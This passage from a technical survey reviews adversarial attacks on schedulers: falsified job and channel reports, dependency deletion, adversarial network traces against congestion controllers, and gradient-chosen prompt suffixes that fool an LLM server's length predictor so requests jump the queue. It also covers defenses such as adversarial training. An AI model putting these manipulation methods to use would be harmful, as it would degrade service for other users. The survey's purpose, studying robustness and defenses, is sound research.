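The experiment measured the user's gain, not the harm to the cluster. In the earlier queue of two 10-second jobs and one 100-second job, a user who moves the second 10-second job to the front gains 10 seconds and delays another user by 10 seconds. A user who moves the 100-second job to the front gains 20 seconds but delays the other two users by 100 seconds each. An attacker who wanted to slow the whole cluster would move the long job, whereas a selfish user would move their own. Zhang, Wang and Zomaya warn that splitting may slow the background jobs, but they do not measure the effect.

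### Edits that cannot make the problem harder

When an edited job takes longer to schedule, the edit may simply have made the problem harder. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, rule this out by allowing only edits that cannot worsen the best possible result. They call the framework ROCO. Let Q be the original problem, Q̃ the edited one, c the cost of the solver's answer and c* the lowest possible cost. The attack succeeds if

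c*(Q̃) ≤ c*(Q) and c(Q̃) > c(Q)

The gap to the optimum, c − c*, must then have widened by at least the rise in c. This conclusion does not require knowing c*, so the test also works on large scheduling problems.

For job graphs, the permitted edit is to delete dependencies. Every schedule that was valid before the deletion is still valid, so the shortest possible makespan cannot rise, but a scheduler can still do worse. Suppose two machines must run jobs A and B, which take 2 seconds each, and job C, which takes 4 seconds, and B must wait for A. A shortest-job-first scheduler starts A and C together, runs B when A ends, and finishes after 4 seconds. Without the dependency, it starts A and B together, runs C when they end, and finishes after 6 seconds. The shortest possible makespan is 4 seconds in both cases.

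Lu and colleagues search for such deletions with a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning. It deletes one dependency at each step and is rewarded by how much worse the solver's solution becomes. The method only needs to run the solver and measure the solution, so it works on rules, learned policies and commercial software. They tested three rules on graphs built from TPC-H jobs, with ten test problems of each size. The *critical path* rule first runs the chain of dependent work that takes longest.

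| Rule | Makespan before, 100 jobs | Makespan after, 100 jobs | Increase with 50, 100 and 150 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | 1.92 | 1.93 | 1.4%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
| Critical path | 1.60 | 1.75 | 9.3%, 9.2%, 6.8% |
| Tetris | 1.52 | 1.75 | 14.2%, 15.4%, 12.7% |

*Makespans are in hundreds of thousands of time units.*

Which rule is most robust depends on whether we compare the percentage increase in makespan or the makespan after the attack. Shortest job first had the smallest percentage increase, but its makespans were already the longest before the attack. Tetris worsened the most, but at all three sizes it still finished sooner after the attack than shortest job first did before it. Lu and colleagues compare makespans after the attack, so they rank Tetris first for 50 and 150 jobs and critical path narrowly first for 100.

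Much of Tetris's loss didn't require a trained attacker. Deleting dependencies at random increased its makespan by 4% to 5% on average. On the 100-job problems, trying many random deletions and keeping the worst increased it by 13%, compared with 15% for the trained attacker.

The job-graph tests did not include a learned scheduler, but Lu and colleagues did test a learned solver, MatNet, on a routing problem. The task is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities when the distance between two cities can depend on the direction of travel. The attack could only halve distances, which cannot lengthen the best tour. With 100 cities, it lengthened MatNet's tours by 2.0%, those from a rule that always goes to the nearest unvisited city by 5.0%, and those from LKH3, a handwritten program that keeps improving a tour by local changes, by 0.6%. The three methods ranked in the same order with 20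 and 50 cities. MatNet was thus more robust than the simple rule and less robust than LKH3, so comparing it with only one of them would have been misleading.

Even the commercial solver Gurobi lost more than 20% on one of the other problems under a fixed time limit, so solvers of every type have bad inputs close to ordinary ones. ROCO changes the actual problem, and the solver receives an accurate description of it. These edits therefore test how well a solver copes with an unusual problem, but provide little evidence about how it handles false readings.

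### False reports to a base station

*FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) attacks the scheduler in a cellular base station, which depends directly on what users report. A base station with several antennas can serve several phones at once on the same frequency if their signals are different enough to separate. The scheduler chooses the phones using *channel state information*, which describes how signals travel between each phone and the antennas. In the smaller of two simulated networks, 8 users share a block of frequencies and the scheduler can pick up to 4 at a time, which gives 162 possible groups. One neural network proposes a choice, another scores the 20 groups nearest to it, and the group with the highest score transmits.

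The attackers are users who send false channel information so that groups containing other users, the victims, get low scores. Those scores also depend on the victims' own channels, which the attackers can't observe. The FGGM method replaces the missing values with ranges. The scheduler's network comes with the average and spread of its training observations, which it uses to rescale its inputs. The attackers assume that each victim's values lie within a set distance of that average.

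For example, suppose a group's score were 3v − 2a, where v is a victim's value, somewhere between 1 and 2, and a is the attacker's report. The score could be at most 6 − 2a, so raising a from 0 to 2 lowers the maximum from 6 to 2, whatever v is. For a real network, a method from formal verification bounds each neuron's response between straight lines and carries these limits forward to the output. The attackers then use the gradient to find the reports that minimize the upper limit. They compute these false values once and send them throughout the attack. The limits always contain the true score, but they get looser as the assumed ranges widen. The method worked much better than trying sample values for the victims only when the ranges were fairly narrow.

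When all users reported honestly, the worst-served victim in the small network received 88.5 megabytes per second. This fell to 26.6, a loss of 70%, when four of the eight users attacked, and to 52.3 under an attack based on sample values. In a larger network, where 8 of the 16 users attacked, the loss was 46%. A single attacker had a much smaller effect. Le and colleagues measured it at up to 9.5%, but their baseline was a user who sends random values, not an honest one.

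When half the users sent random values, the learned scheduler did no better than picking users at random. Much of the loss may therefore come from the number of bad reports, and carefully calculating the values adds to it.

In the larger network, the attack did not noticeably change the *proportional fairness* score, which adds up each chosen user's current data rate divided by that user's past average. Training had rewarded the scheduler for this score, so an operator who watched only the score would have missed the 46% loss. But the attack lowered an index of how equally the users share the total.

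Le and colleagues tested a rule-based scheduler only with honest reports, where it did about as well as the learned policy. The rule checks every group and picks the one with the best proportional fairness score. Since it calculates its scores from the same channel information, false reports could mislead it too. Le and colleagues also cite an earlier attack in which a few users with false channel information subverted a handwritten method of choosing users. Their experiment therefore shows that this learned scheduler is vulnerable, but not whether replacing it with a rule would help.

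The simulation also covered only half a second (500 time slots of one millisecond), in which a user moving at the simulated speed travels about 1.4 meters. It is still unknown whether one set of false values would keep working for minutes.

*Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, another study of a learned radio scheduler, found losses of a similar size. Manipulating the policy's observations cut users' data rates by up to 40% and packet delivery by up to 78%.

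### What an attacker needs

These experiments give the attacker very different powers.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must change | Could an ordinary user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided changes to a job (Zhang) | The network's weights, or a good copy, and the current queue | The job's features or structure | Rarely |
| Splitting a stage (Zhang and colleagues) | That the scheduler favors small stages | How the job divides its data | Yes |
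| Deleting dependencies (Lu and colleagues) | The solver's result after each trial edit | Dependencies anywhere in the workload | No |
| False channel information (Le and colleagues) | The network's weights and its rescaling values | The radio signals or reports of one or more phones | Only with modified phones and a leaked network |

A cluster user normally can't see the scheduler's weights or the details of other people's jobs. Attackers without such access usually train a substitute network and hope that perturbations found on it also work on the target. But operators train schedulers on their own workloads, so a substitute trained on public data may behave differently. The user also can't edit some features directly. For example, if the scheduler takes task durations from records of earlier runs, the user would have to make those runs faster or slower to change them.

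Splitting a stage is far more practical because it uses an ordinary Spark option and needs no inside knowledge. A user could discover the benefit by submitting the same job in two forms and timing both. The effect was modest, at about 11%. The 70% loss at the base station required a copy of the network and control of half the users, assumptions that Le and colleagues defend as a worst case operators should prepare for.

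ROCO is better understood as a test for engineers than as a model of an attacker. An engineer with a simulator can delete a dependency that the program needs and run the same workload repeatedly to see which deletion does the most damage, but a user can't do either.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defense is *adversarial training*, further training of a policy on inputs found to make it fail. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to choose the weights θ that give the highest average value of

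min over allowed δ of (total reward when the policy reads x + δ)

so that the policy does as well as possible under the worst permitted perturbation δ. In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator.
2. Use its gradient to find a perturbation of what it reads.
3. Let it act on the altered reading while the simulator continues from the true state.
4. Adjust θ according to the reward that follows.

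Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run again in every round. A perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. An early study, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), retrained a Pong policy on both random noise and fast-gradient perturbations and examined how its resistance changed.

Zhang applied adversarial training to a cluster scheduler. Afterward, fewer of the user's altered jobs gained an advantage, and those that did gained less. Zhang, Wang and Zomaya followed this work with *Robustness Analysis and Enhancement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Schedulers* (2023). Other researchers have applied adversarial training to Orca, a congestion controller. Le and colleagues attribute their scheduler's collapse under random reports mainly to the lack of adversarial training, but they did not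 test this explanation by training a hardened version.

Adversarial training teaches a policy to resist the perturbations used in training, but other perturbations may still succeed. For example, training on small changes to task durations does not expose a policy to split stages. A fair test therefore needs a new attack computed against the retrained policy, preferably one of a different type. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), notes that adversarial training requires substantial computation and cites evidence that neural networks with state-of-the-art defenses can still fail against more sophisticated attacks.

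False declarations are harder to train against. Suppose one user honestly declares a 5-second job and another declares 5 seconds for a job that needs 100 seconds. If everything else the policy reads is the same, no amount of training can make it treat the two jobs differently. It can only learn to give declared lengths less weight, which makes the schedule worse when users are honest. Preferential round robin makes the same tradeoff when λ is small.

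Edits that change the job itself don't force this trade-off. A split stage actually has one task, and a graph without a dependency can run in a new order, so the input still determines the right answer. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler and colleagues (2022) argue that a sufficiently expressive neural solver can be both accurate and robust under such edits. But the solvers they tested generalized poorly to small changes in the problem.

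## Measurements of predicted job lengths in language-model serving

Unlike supercomputer users, people who send requests to a language model don't declare how long their jobs will run, so the server has to predict the length of each answer from the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences the prediction. The server then runs the requests in order of predicted length, as in the arrangement Kumar and colleagues analyzed, but it works on many at once. The language model is only the workload here, unlike in systems where a language model allocates the GPUs.

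### Why answer length matters

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the GPU generates one token for every request in the current *batch*, and when a request finishes, another can take its place. A request with a long answer may stay in the batch for hundreds of steps while requests with short answers wait.

Each request also takes up memory, because the server stores intermediate results for every token in a *key-value cache*, which grows at each step. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, put the cache for one 512-token sequence in GPT-3 at 2.3 gigabytes or more. The number of requests that fit in a batch therefore depends on lengths the server doesn't yet know. Overestimating them leaves memory unused, while underestimating them can exhaust memory partway through and force the server to discard or move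 unfinished work.

Short requests also get their tokens more slowly when they share a batch with a request that has a long answer. Yao and Zhou (2026) explain in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* that the time for a step depends largely on the longest request in the batch.

Fu, Zhu and colleagues (*Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank*, 2024) note that most servers at the time handled requests first come, first served, so a long request could delay the short ones behind it, like the 100-second job in the earlier queue.

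### From prompt to batch

1. The prompt arrives, and a predictor estimates the answer's length or its rank among the waiting requests.
2. The scheduler sorts the queue by that estimate.
3. It fills the batch from the front of the queue until it runs out of memory or places.
4. The GPU produces one token for each request in the batch.
5. The scheduler removes finished requests, may revise its estimates for the others, and sorts again.

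Fu and colleagues predict only how jobs rank by length, because a shortest-first rule needs only their order. Their predictor, a language model with 125 or 350 million parameters, gives each prompt a single score. They trained it on 10,000 prompts and the lengths of the served model's answers to sort groups of 32 prompts by answer length. It scores each prompt once, on arrival, and adds less than 2% to the total running time.

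TRAIL, a system by Shahout and colleagues, revises its estimate of a response's remaining length after every token. It feeds activations from an internal layer of the served model to a small network, which assigns a probability to each of ten ranges of remaining length between 0 and 512 tokens. The estimate is the probability-weighted average of the ranges' midpoints. Single predictions are noisy, so TRAIL combines them across tokens. If two ranges seem equally likely and the next two predictions each favor the shorter one by 80% to 20%, the odds become 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 to 1. After each token, TRAIL also moves a little probability to the next shorter range, because one fewer token remains.

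A request with a shorter estimate can interrupt a running one, but the server must then either keep the interrupted request's cache in memory or rebuild it later. TRAIL therefore allows interruptions only until the answer reaches a set fraction of its first predicted length. With a fraction of 0.8, a request first predicted to produce 100 tokens cannot be interrupted after 80. This setting gave lower latency than 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

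### Counting misordered pairs

*Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ, measures how well a predicted order matches the true one. If C pairs of requests are in the right order, D pairs are in the wrong order and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The rank correlation between predicted and actual lengths is 1 if the predicted order is perfect, −1 if it is reversed, and about 0 if it is unrelated to length. Suppose four requests need 10, 20, 30 and 400 tokens, and the server handles one at a time at one token per second.

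| Order | Wrong pairs, of 6 | τ | Mean completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 400 | 0 | 1 | 140 s |
| 20, 10, 30, 400 | 1 | 0.67 | 142.5 s |
| 10, 20, 400, 30 | 1 | 0.67 | 232.5 s |
| 400, 30, 20, 10 | 6 | −1 | 435 s |

The second and third orders have the same τ, but one mistake adds 37 times as much delay as the other, because τ counts wrong pairs without weighting them by the difference in length. Fu and colleagues saw the same problem with real requests. Shuffling the predictions for the shortest 70% of requests and shuffling them for the longest 70% both gave a τ of 0.5, but the latencies differed by a factor of 1.8.

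### Accuracy and latency

Fu and colleagues sent bursts of 2,000 requests to Llama-3-70B, using prompts from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of real chatbot conversations. They measured latency as a request's completion time in seconds divided by the number of tokens in its answer, averaged over all requests.

| Order based on | τ, ShareGPT | Latency, ShareGPT | τ, LMSYS | Latency, LMSYS |
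|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (first come, first served) | about 0 | 1.44 | about 0 | 2.17 |
| Classifier with ten wide length ranges | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.17 | 2.23 |
| Classifier with 100-token ranges | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Learned ranking | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lengths from another run of the same prompts | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.54 means about 77% of pairs are in the right order. The last row approximates the best any predictor could do. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths.

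The classifier with ten wide ranges chose the right range for 97% of the LMSYS prompts, but it did slightly worse than first come, first served. Presumably most answers fell in the same range, so the scheduler could not order them. On ShareGPT, even a predictor with a τ of 0.24 reduced latency. When Fu and colleagues trained the learned ranking on one collection and tested it on the other, its τ fell to 0.40 on ShareGPT and 0.45 on LMSYS. Judging by the table, such a predictor would probably still beat first come, first served.

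On Alpaca, a set of written instructions, a standard server using first come, first served had 1.66 to 2.01 times the mean latency of TRAIL. A predictor that read only the prompt had 2.66 times the mean error of TRAIL's revised predictions. Part of the improvement in latency came from TRAIL's scheduling rule, since TRAIL even with the prompt-only predictor beat the standard server. Adding that predictor to the standard server, which favors new requests over running ones, barely helped.

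In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) tested predictors like TRAIL's for four language models. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares positions in the predicted and actual orders and isn't on the same scale as τ, ranged from 0.15 to 0.48 on Alpaca and from 0.32 to 0.72 on UltraChat, a set of open-ended conversations. These predictors had been trained on the lengths of example answers in a dataset, and their predictions were on average about 280 to 350 tokens too low. When Dai and colleagues retrained one on answers from the model it served, the correlation on new Alpaca prompts was 0.91 and the mean error was 49 tokens, compared with 174 for always predicting the median.

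### Scheduling with a range of lengths

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty*, Chen, Ye and Zhou (2025) give the scheduler a lower and an upper limit on each answer's length instead of a single predicted length. They compare two ways of using these limits.

The cautious policy reserves enough memory for the longest output each request may need. Suppose memory holds 10 tokens, and five requests with one-token prompts may each need between 1 and 4 tokens of output. The policy sets aside 5 tokens per request, so it runs two at a time. If every answer is one token long, the requests finish after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 steps, and their completion times total 9 steps. Each request used only 2 tokens, so all five could have run at once, for a total of 5 steps.

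The adaptive policy starts from each request's lower limit. If memory runs out, it cancels the requests with the smallest lower limits, discards their tokens and restarts them later. It sets a canceled request's new lower limit to the number of tokens the request had produced, so it gradually learns which requests are long.

Chen and colleagues divide each policy's total completion time by that of a shortest-first scheduler that knows every length. In the worst case, this ratio is at least r(1 + √r)/2 for the cautious policy, where r is the upper limit divided by the lower one. The adaptive policy's worst-case ratio grows only in proportion to log r, provided memory is very large. For r = 100 and prompts of negligible length, the worst-case ratio is at least 550 for the cautious policy and about 2.3 for the adaptive one, the latter estimated from a curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to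 computed values.

They also ran simulations on 2,000 real conversations. When the predicted length of every request was given only as a range from 1 to 1,000 tokens, the adaptive policy's latency nearly matched that of the scheduler that knew the true lengths. The cautious policy was much slower, though its latency almost halved when the ranges narrowed to 100 tokens.

In all these simulations, the true length lay within the predicted range. *LLM Serving Optimization with Variable Prefill and Decode Lengths* (2025) notes that this is an assumption about the predictor, which the scheduler can't guarantee. In one experiment, the lower limit was also a fixed fraction of the true length, so sorting requests by it gave the correct order. The simulations therefore show that the adaptive policy handles imprecise predictions, but they don't test wrong ones, such as a range of 1 to 100 tokens for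 a 400-token answer. The policy also assumes that a restarted request produces an answer of the same length, which may not be true when the model picks tokens at random.

Yao and Zhou's scheduler limits how much long requests slow short ones. It lets requests share a batch only if the numbers of tokens they have processed differ by no more than a set gap. When all requests are present at the start and their lengths are known, its throughput is at least 3/4 of the best possible under the same gap. If it plans with upper limits that exceed the true lengths by up to a fraction ε, the guarantee for batches of B requests falls to

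(3/4) / (1 + Bε)

With 32 requests per batch and limits 10% too high, the throughput guarantee is only 18%, though actual throughput may be much better. The gap limit holds however bad the predictions are, because the scheduler checks actual progress. The throughput guarantee doesn't apply when requests arrive over time. Yao and Zhou prove that in that case, with batches of two, no deterministic scheduler that must finish what it starts can guarantee more than about 62%.

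They also simulated batches of 50 requests with known lengths. With a gap of 300 tokens, the serving cost was 38% lower than under first come, first served, and throughput was 20% higher. They calculated the cost of every request in a batch as if it were as far along as the longest, which favors a scheduler that groups similar requests.

### Protecting long requests from starvation

If short requests keep arriving, a shortest-first rule can leave a long one waiting indefinitely. Fu and colleagues' scheduler counts the steps in which it passes over each request. When the count reaches a threshold, the request gets priority for a limited number of steps and then returns to its usual rank.

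They judged this safeguard by the longest time a user waits for the first token or between later tokens. On average, it cut this wait by a factor of up to 3.4. Latency rose by less than 10% in most cases and less than 30% in all of them. Because the count depends on actual waiting, it also protects a short request that the predictor mistakes for a long one. But it doesn't stop a long request from going first when the predictor mistakes it for a short one.

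### Prompts that lower the prediction

Dai and colleagues tested whether users can deliberately move up the queue. They added 20 tokens to the end of each prompt, using the predictor's gradient to choose tokens that lowered the predicted length. Predictions fell by 73% to 83% on average on Alpaca, depending on the model, and by 7% to 33% on UltraChat. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, the average prediction fell by 83%, but the average answer shrank only from 455 tokens to 448.

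The retrained predictor was more accurate on ordinary prompts, but this did not protect it from the attack. The attack cut its mean predicted length from 416 tokens to 48, while the mean actual length fell from 426 to 346.

In a test of TRAIL with 25 requests and a batch size of 16, the five requests with altered prompts finished 1.53 times as fast on average and moved up four or five places. The mean time for the other 20 barely changed, but 43% of them finished later, and the slowdown at the 95th percentile was 1.45.

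Queue order explains only part of this speedup, because the altered prompts also led to shorter answers in these runs. Dai and colleagues separated the causes in another set of runs.

| Change to the five requests | Speedup under TRAIL | Speedup under first come, first served |
|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt and lower prediction | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| Lower prediction only | 1.10 | not tested |
| Altered prompt only | 1.18 | not tested |
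| Altered prompt and lower prediction, all answers 512 tokens long | 1.05 | 1.00 |

First come, first served ignores predictions, so a false prediction can't have caused its speedup of 1.22. The lower prediction alone gave a speedup of about 10%, close to the 11% that users gained by splitting a stage under Decima. These figures are uncertain because they average only five sets of requests. With 64 places, all 25 requests could run at once, and the lower prediction alone gave no speedup.

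The attack has other drawbacks for the user. It requires full access to a model and its predictor, although suffixes made for Llama-3-8B also lowered Mistral-7B's predictions by 59%, and those made for Mistral-7B lowered Llama-3-8B's by 25%. It also makes the answers worse. On Alpaca, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that a judge model preferred to the dataset's own fell from 84% to 23%.

Revising the prediction during generation weakens the deception. Among answers that reached 256 tokens, the average gap between the predictions for original and altered prompts shrank from 95 tokens at the start to 20 at token 256. But the correction may come too late, because under TRAIL's rule a request first predicted to take 20 tokens can no longer be interrupted after 16, even if it has 400 left. The 1,000-second job with an estimate of 900 seconds became impossible to displace in much the same way.

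As a defense, Dai and colleagues rounded all predictions up to multiples of 128 tokens. The attackers' speedup fell from 1.42 to 1.25, and other users' 95th-percentile slowdown fell from 1.43 to 1.13. Since shorter answers alone can produce a speedup of about 1.2, rounding may have removed most of the benefit of jumping the queue. It also discards information about the order of honest users' requests.

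### Prompts that change the actual length

Users can also shorten the answer itself by asking the model to be brief. Two such instructions cut Llama-3-8B's average answer from 455 tokens to 345 and 315, and the judge preferred 90.5% of these answers to the dataset's own. A prediction of a short answer is correct for such a prompt, and the user moves up the queue because the request takes less work.

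Other attacks make a model write very long, repetitive or endless answers. Dai and colleagues distinguish these attacks from their own because these increase the real work instead of hiding it. Such attacks don't need to fool a predictor, and they can also cause long delays under first come, first served. If the predictor expects a long answer, a shortest-first rule puts the request behind the others and limits the delay. If it doesn't, the request goes ahead of shorter ones and holds its place until the answer ends or reaches the server's length limit.

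## Adversaries trained against congestion controllers

A congestion controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it reads next. If it sends too fast, for example, it builds up a queue that it must then react to. An adversary can use this loop to set up a failure several steps ahead, whereas a split stage or an altered prompt works by changing one choice or prediction. To find attack sequences, researchers train a second policy that watches the network and earns a reward when the controller does badly.

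### How a sender sets its rate

The slowest link on a path, the *bottleneck*, stores packets in a buffer when they arrive faster than it can forward them, and drops packets when the buffer is full. The sender can't observe the buffer, so it uses acknowledgments to determine which packets arrived and how long each round trip took. It then adjusts its *congestion window*, the amount of data it may have in transit.

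Suppose the bottleneck carries 48 megabits per second (Mbps) and a round trip takes 20 milliseconds when the buffer is empty. A 120-kilobyte window fills the link exactly, and a 60-kilobyte window wastes half the capacity. A 240-kilobyte window delivers data no faster than the 120-kilobyte one, but it keeps 120 kilobytes in the buffer, so every packet waits another 20 milliseconds. Researchers therefore judge a controller by its *utilization*, the share of capacity it uses, and its *queuing delay*, the time packets spend in the buffer.

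Cubic, a widely used congestion controller, enlarges its window until the network drops a packet, then shrinks the window. Vegas slows down when round trips get longer. BBR sets its sending rate from estimates of the link's capacity and the shortest possible round trip. Illinois reacts to both loss and delay. LP is for background transfers and gives way to other traffic at an early sign of delay.

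Orca adds a neural network to Cubic. Cubic adjusts the window with each acknowledgment, and at longer intervals the network picks a number a between −1 and 1 and sets

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The network can therefore cut Cubic's window to a quarter of its size or quadruple it. Canopy works the same way, but its training also rewards it for properties that a verifier can prove. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the Canopy paper, showed why Orca might need this. Random errors of up to 5% in Orca's delay readings made it leave much of the link idle on one bandwidth *trace*, a record of how a link's capacity changes over time.

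### From a workshop idea to AdvNet

In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to generate network conditions in which a protocol fails even though good performance is possible. They applied the method to congestion control and video streaming, and used it to make learned protocols more robust. In *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can make PCC, a data-driven congestion controller, ineffective by manipulating packets.

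Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, extended Gilad's approach to the controllers in the Linux kernel. Their score compares the target with a reference controller under the same conditions:

score = (reference's result − target's result) / the larger of the two

AdvNet searches for complete network traces rather than using reinforcement learning. Each trace has one buffer size for the whole run and a series of intervals lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, each with a bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a latency between 5 and 100 milliseconds. A reinforcement learning adversary would have to change the network for both controllers at the same moment, but small timing differences made the two runs drift apart, and the adversary acted on stale information.

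AdvNet searches with a *genetic algorithm*. It runs a population of traces, swaps segments between promising ones, changes some values at random and repeats. Real network software behaves slightly differently on every run, so the highest score is usually due partly to chance. To account for this, AdvNet spends the last tenth of its time rerunning the best 25 traces and dropping the worse half after each round. The genetic algorithm's traces scored 23% higher on average than random ones.

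Ahmed and colleagues tested 17 rule-based controllers against one another, once on throughput alone and once with equal weight on throughput and delay. The search succeeded in 448 of 544 cases, and every controller did much worse than some other controller on at least one trace. CDG, which reacts to delay, was the hardest to attack when delay counted, while LP and H-TCP did best on throughput alone. On throughput alone, Vegas scored above 0.9 against every reference, which means it delivered less than a tenth as much data as the reference did.

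Some of the failures were bugs. One trace kept round trips long for about a second and then shortened them abruptly, so later packets overtook earlier ones. Linux then lost track of which packets had arrived, and BBR stalled. The search did not find this bug again in a newer kernel, but it found traces on which version 3 of BBR had less than a fifth of version 1's throughput. AdvNet shows that rule-based controllers can fail badly, but it did not test learned ones.

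### Why a negated reward misleads

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared learned and rule-based controllers. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent against each controller, which ran on an emulated link carrying real packets. At each step, the agent reads the state of the network and changes either the link's bandwidth or one of the controller's measurements.

The obvious reward for such an agent is the negative of the controller's own reward. Orca and Canopy train on

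R = D × (throughput − λ × loss rate) / maximum bandwidth

where λ sets the penalty for loss. D is 1 while round trips are close to their minimum and shrinks as they get longer. An agent rewarded with −R tries to lower utilization and raise delay at the same time, but these aims conflict, because a sender that slows down also empties the queue. When Chen and colleagues tried this reward, the agent mainly raised the delay of Orca and Canopy. With BBR and Vegas it cut utilization, but their delay fell too. These results don't show which controllers suffered more, since BBR and Vegas may simply have traded speed for shorter queues.

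The improved agent's reward at each step is −U, where U is utilization, minus a penalty α if both the latest queuing delay and the average over the last few steps are below a floor τ. The floor is the controller's average delay without an adversary. If τ is 5 milliseconds and α is 0.5, an agent that lowers utilization to 60% with a delay of 1 millisecond receives −1.1. An agent that lowers it only to 70%, but with a delay of 6 milliseconds, receives a higher reward of −0.7.

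### Misreading the shortest round trip

Many controllers compare the current round-trip time with the shortest they have recorded and attribute the difference to queueing. If the true minimum is 20 milliseconds and the latest round trip took 24, packets waited in the queue for 4 milliseconds. If the agent lowers the recorded minimum to 10, the controller calculates a wait of 14 milliseconds and slows down on a nearly empty link. If the agent raises it to 30, the controller detects no queue and speeds up.

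Chen and colleagues let the agent change this reading by up to 5% or up to 50%. They trained it on four synthetic traces from Yang and colleagues' collection and tested it on the other 14. They left Cubic out of this test because it ignores round-trip times.

| Controller | Utilization, no error | Up to 5% error | Up to 50% error | Fall at 50%, in points | Relative fall at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
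| Orca (learned) | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 7.7 | 9.5% |
| Canopy (learned) | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 2.6 | 2.8% |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 14.7 | 18.0% |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 10.6 | 15.0% |

With measurement errors of up to 50%, the learned controllers, Canopy and Orca, lost less than the rule-based ones, Vegas and BBR, in both points and relative terms. But Chen and colleagues regard 50% as a stress test and about 5% as realistic noise. At 5%, Vegas was as steady as Canopy and slightly steadier than Orca, and only BBR lost more than a point.

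At 5%, Orca's 95th-percentile queuing delay rose from 12.5 to 19.0 milliseconds, a larger increase than for any other controller, while its mean delay barely changed. Utilization also doesn't reflect this increase, which would affect an application such as a video call more than the loss of one point of utilization.

The floor on delay did not hold perfectly either. With 50% errors, Vegas's mean delay fell from 2.9 to 2.7 milliseconds and its 95th percentile fell from 6.5 to 4.4. Vegas may therefore have lost some of its utilization in exchange for lower delay, a trade-off the floor was supposed to rule out.

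On traces recorded from mobile networks, errors of up to 50% reduced link utilization by 4.3 percentage points for Orca, 1.1 for Canopy, 7.0 for BBR and 11.5 for Vegas. BBR lost more than Orca, but under attack it still used 83.1% of the link, about as much as Orca used without an attack. A policy that loses more can therefore still be the better choice, as with Tetris and shortest job first in the job-graph tests.

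### Adversarial bandwidth

Chen and colleagues then let the agent control the link's bandwidth instead. With complete freedom between 1 and 96 Mbps, it jumped from one extreme to the other between steps. A sender learns of a change only after a delay, so such a trace reveals little about any particular controller. They therefore gave the agent a smoothness budget δ, which limits the average change over the last k steps:

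(1/k) Σ |b(i) − b(i−1)| ≤ δ

Here b(i) is the bandwidth at step i. They set δ to 48 Mbps, which is still generous because the bandwidth can switch between 10 and 58 Mbps at every step.

A separate agent was trained against each of six controllers, and the trace that hurt each controller most was replayed on the other five. Ten random traces with the same limits served as the baseline.

| Controller | Utilization, random traces | Trace made for this controller | Worst of the six traces | Largest fall, in points | Largest relative fall |
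|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12.1 | 12.7% |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 | 7.8% |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 16.7 | 25.7% |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18.4 | 18.7% |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 18.8 | 19.9% |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 29.6 | 34.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust than rule-based ones, and the largest drops in performance support this. Measuring each drop as a share of the controller's starting performance changes the order among the rule-based controllers, because Vegas starts so low, but both learned controllers still rank as more robust.

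On the traces made specifically for each controller, Canopy lost 7.0 points, Cubic 7.7, Orca 10.1 and LP 10.2, so Cubic did better than Orca. Learned and rule-based controllers are clearly divided only when the transferred traces are counted too. Cubic did worst on the trace made for Vegas, where it lost 11 points more than on the trace made for Cubic. The agent trained against Cubic must have stopped far short of the worst case, and the agents trained against Orca and Canopy may have done so too. Each loss in the table is therefore a lower limit on what a better search could find.

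Because Orca contains Cubic, running both on the same trace roughly shows what the neural network contributes. On the trace made for Orca, Cubic alone used 95.4% of the link and Orca only 85.5%. On the trace made for Vegas, Cubic used 75.7% and Orca 90.9%. Orca had higher utilization than Cubic on four of the six traces, but a longer queuing delay on all six. The neural network thus seems to prevent some of Cubic's failures but add others.

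### Large moves at the right time

On the bandwidth trace made for Canopy, Chen and colleagues found that learned controllers adjusted their windows less smoothly than rules with fixed thresholds. The average change in the window was 6,545 for Orca and 7,149 for Canopy, but 180 for Cubic, 158 for Vegas and under 1,000 for Illinois and LP. A logarithmic measure, which reduces the effect of very large windows, gave the same result. These measurements count against one explanation they considered, that learned controllers resist bad traces because they adjust their windows more smoothly.

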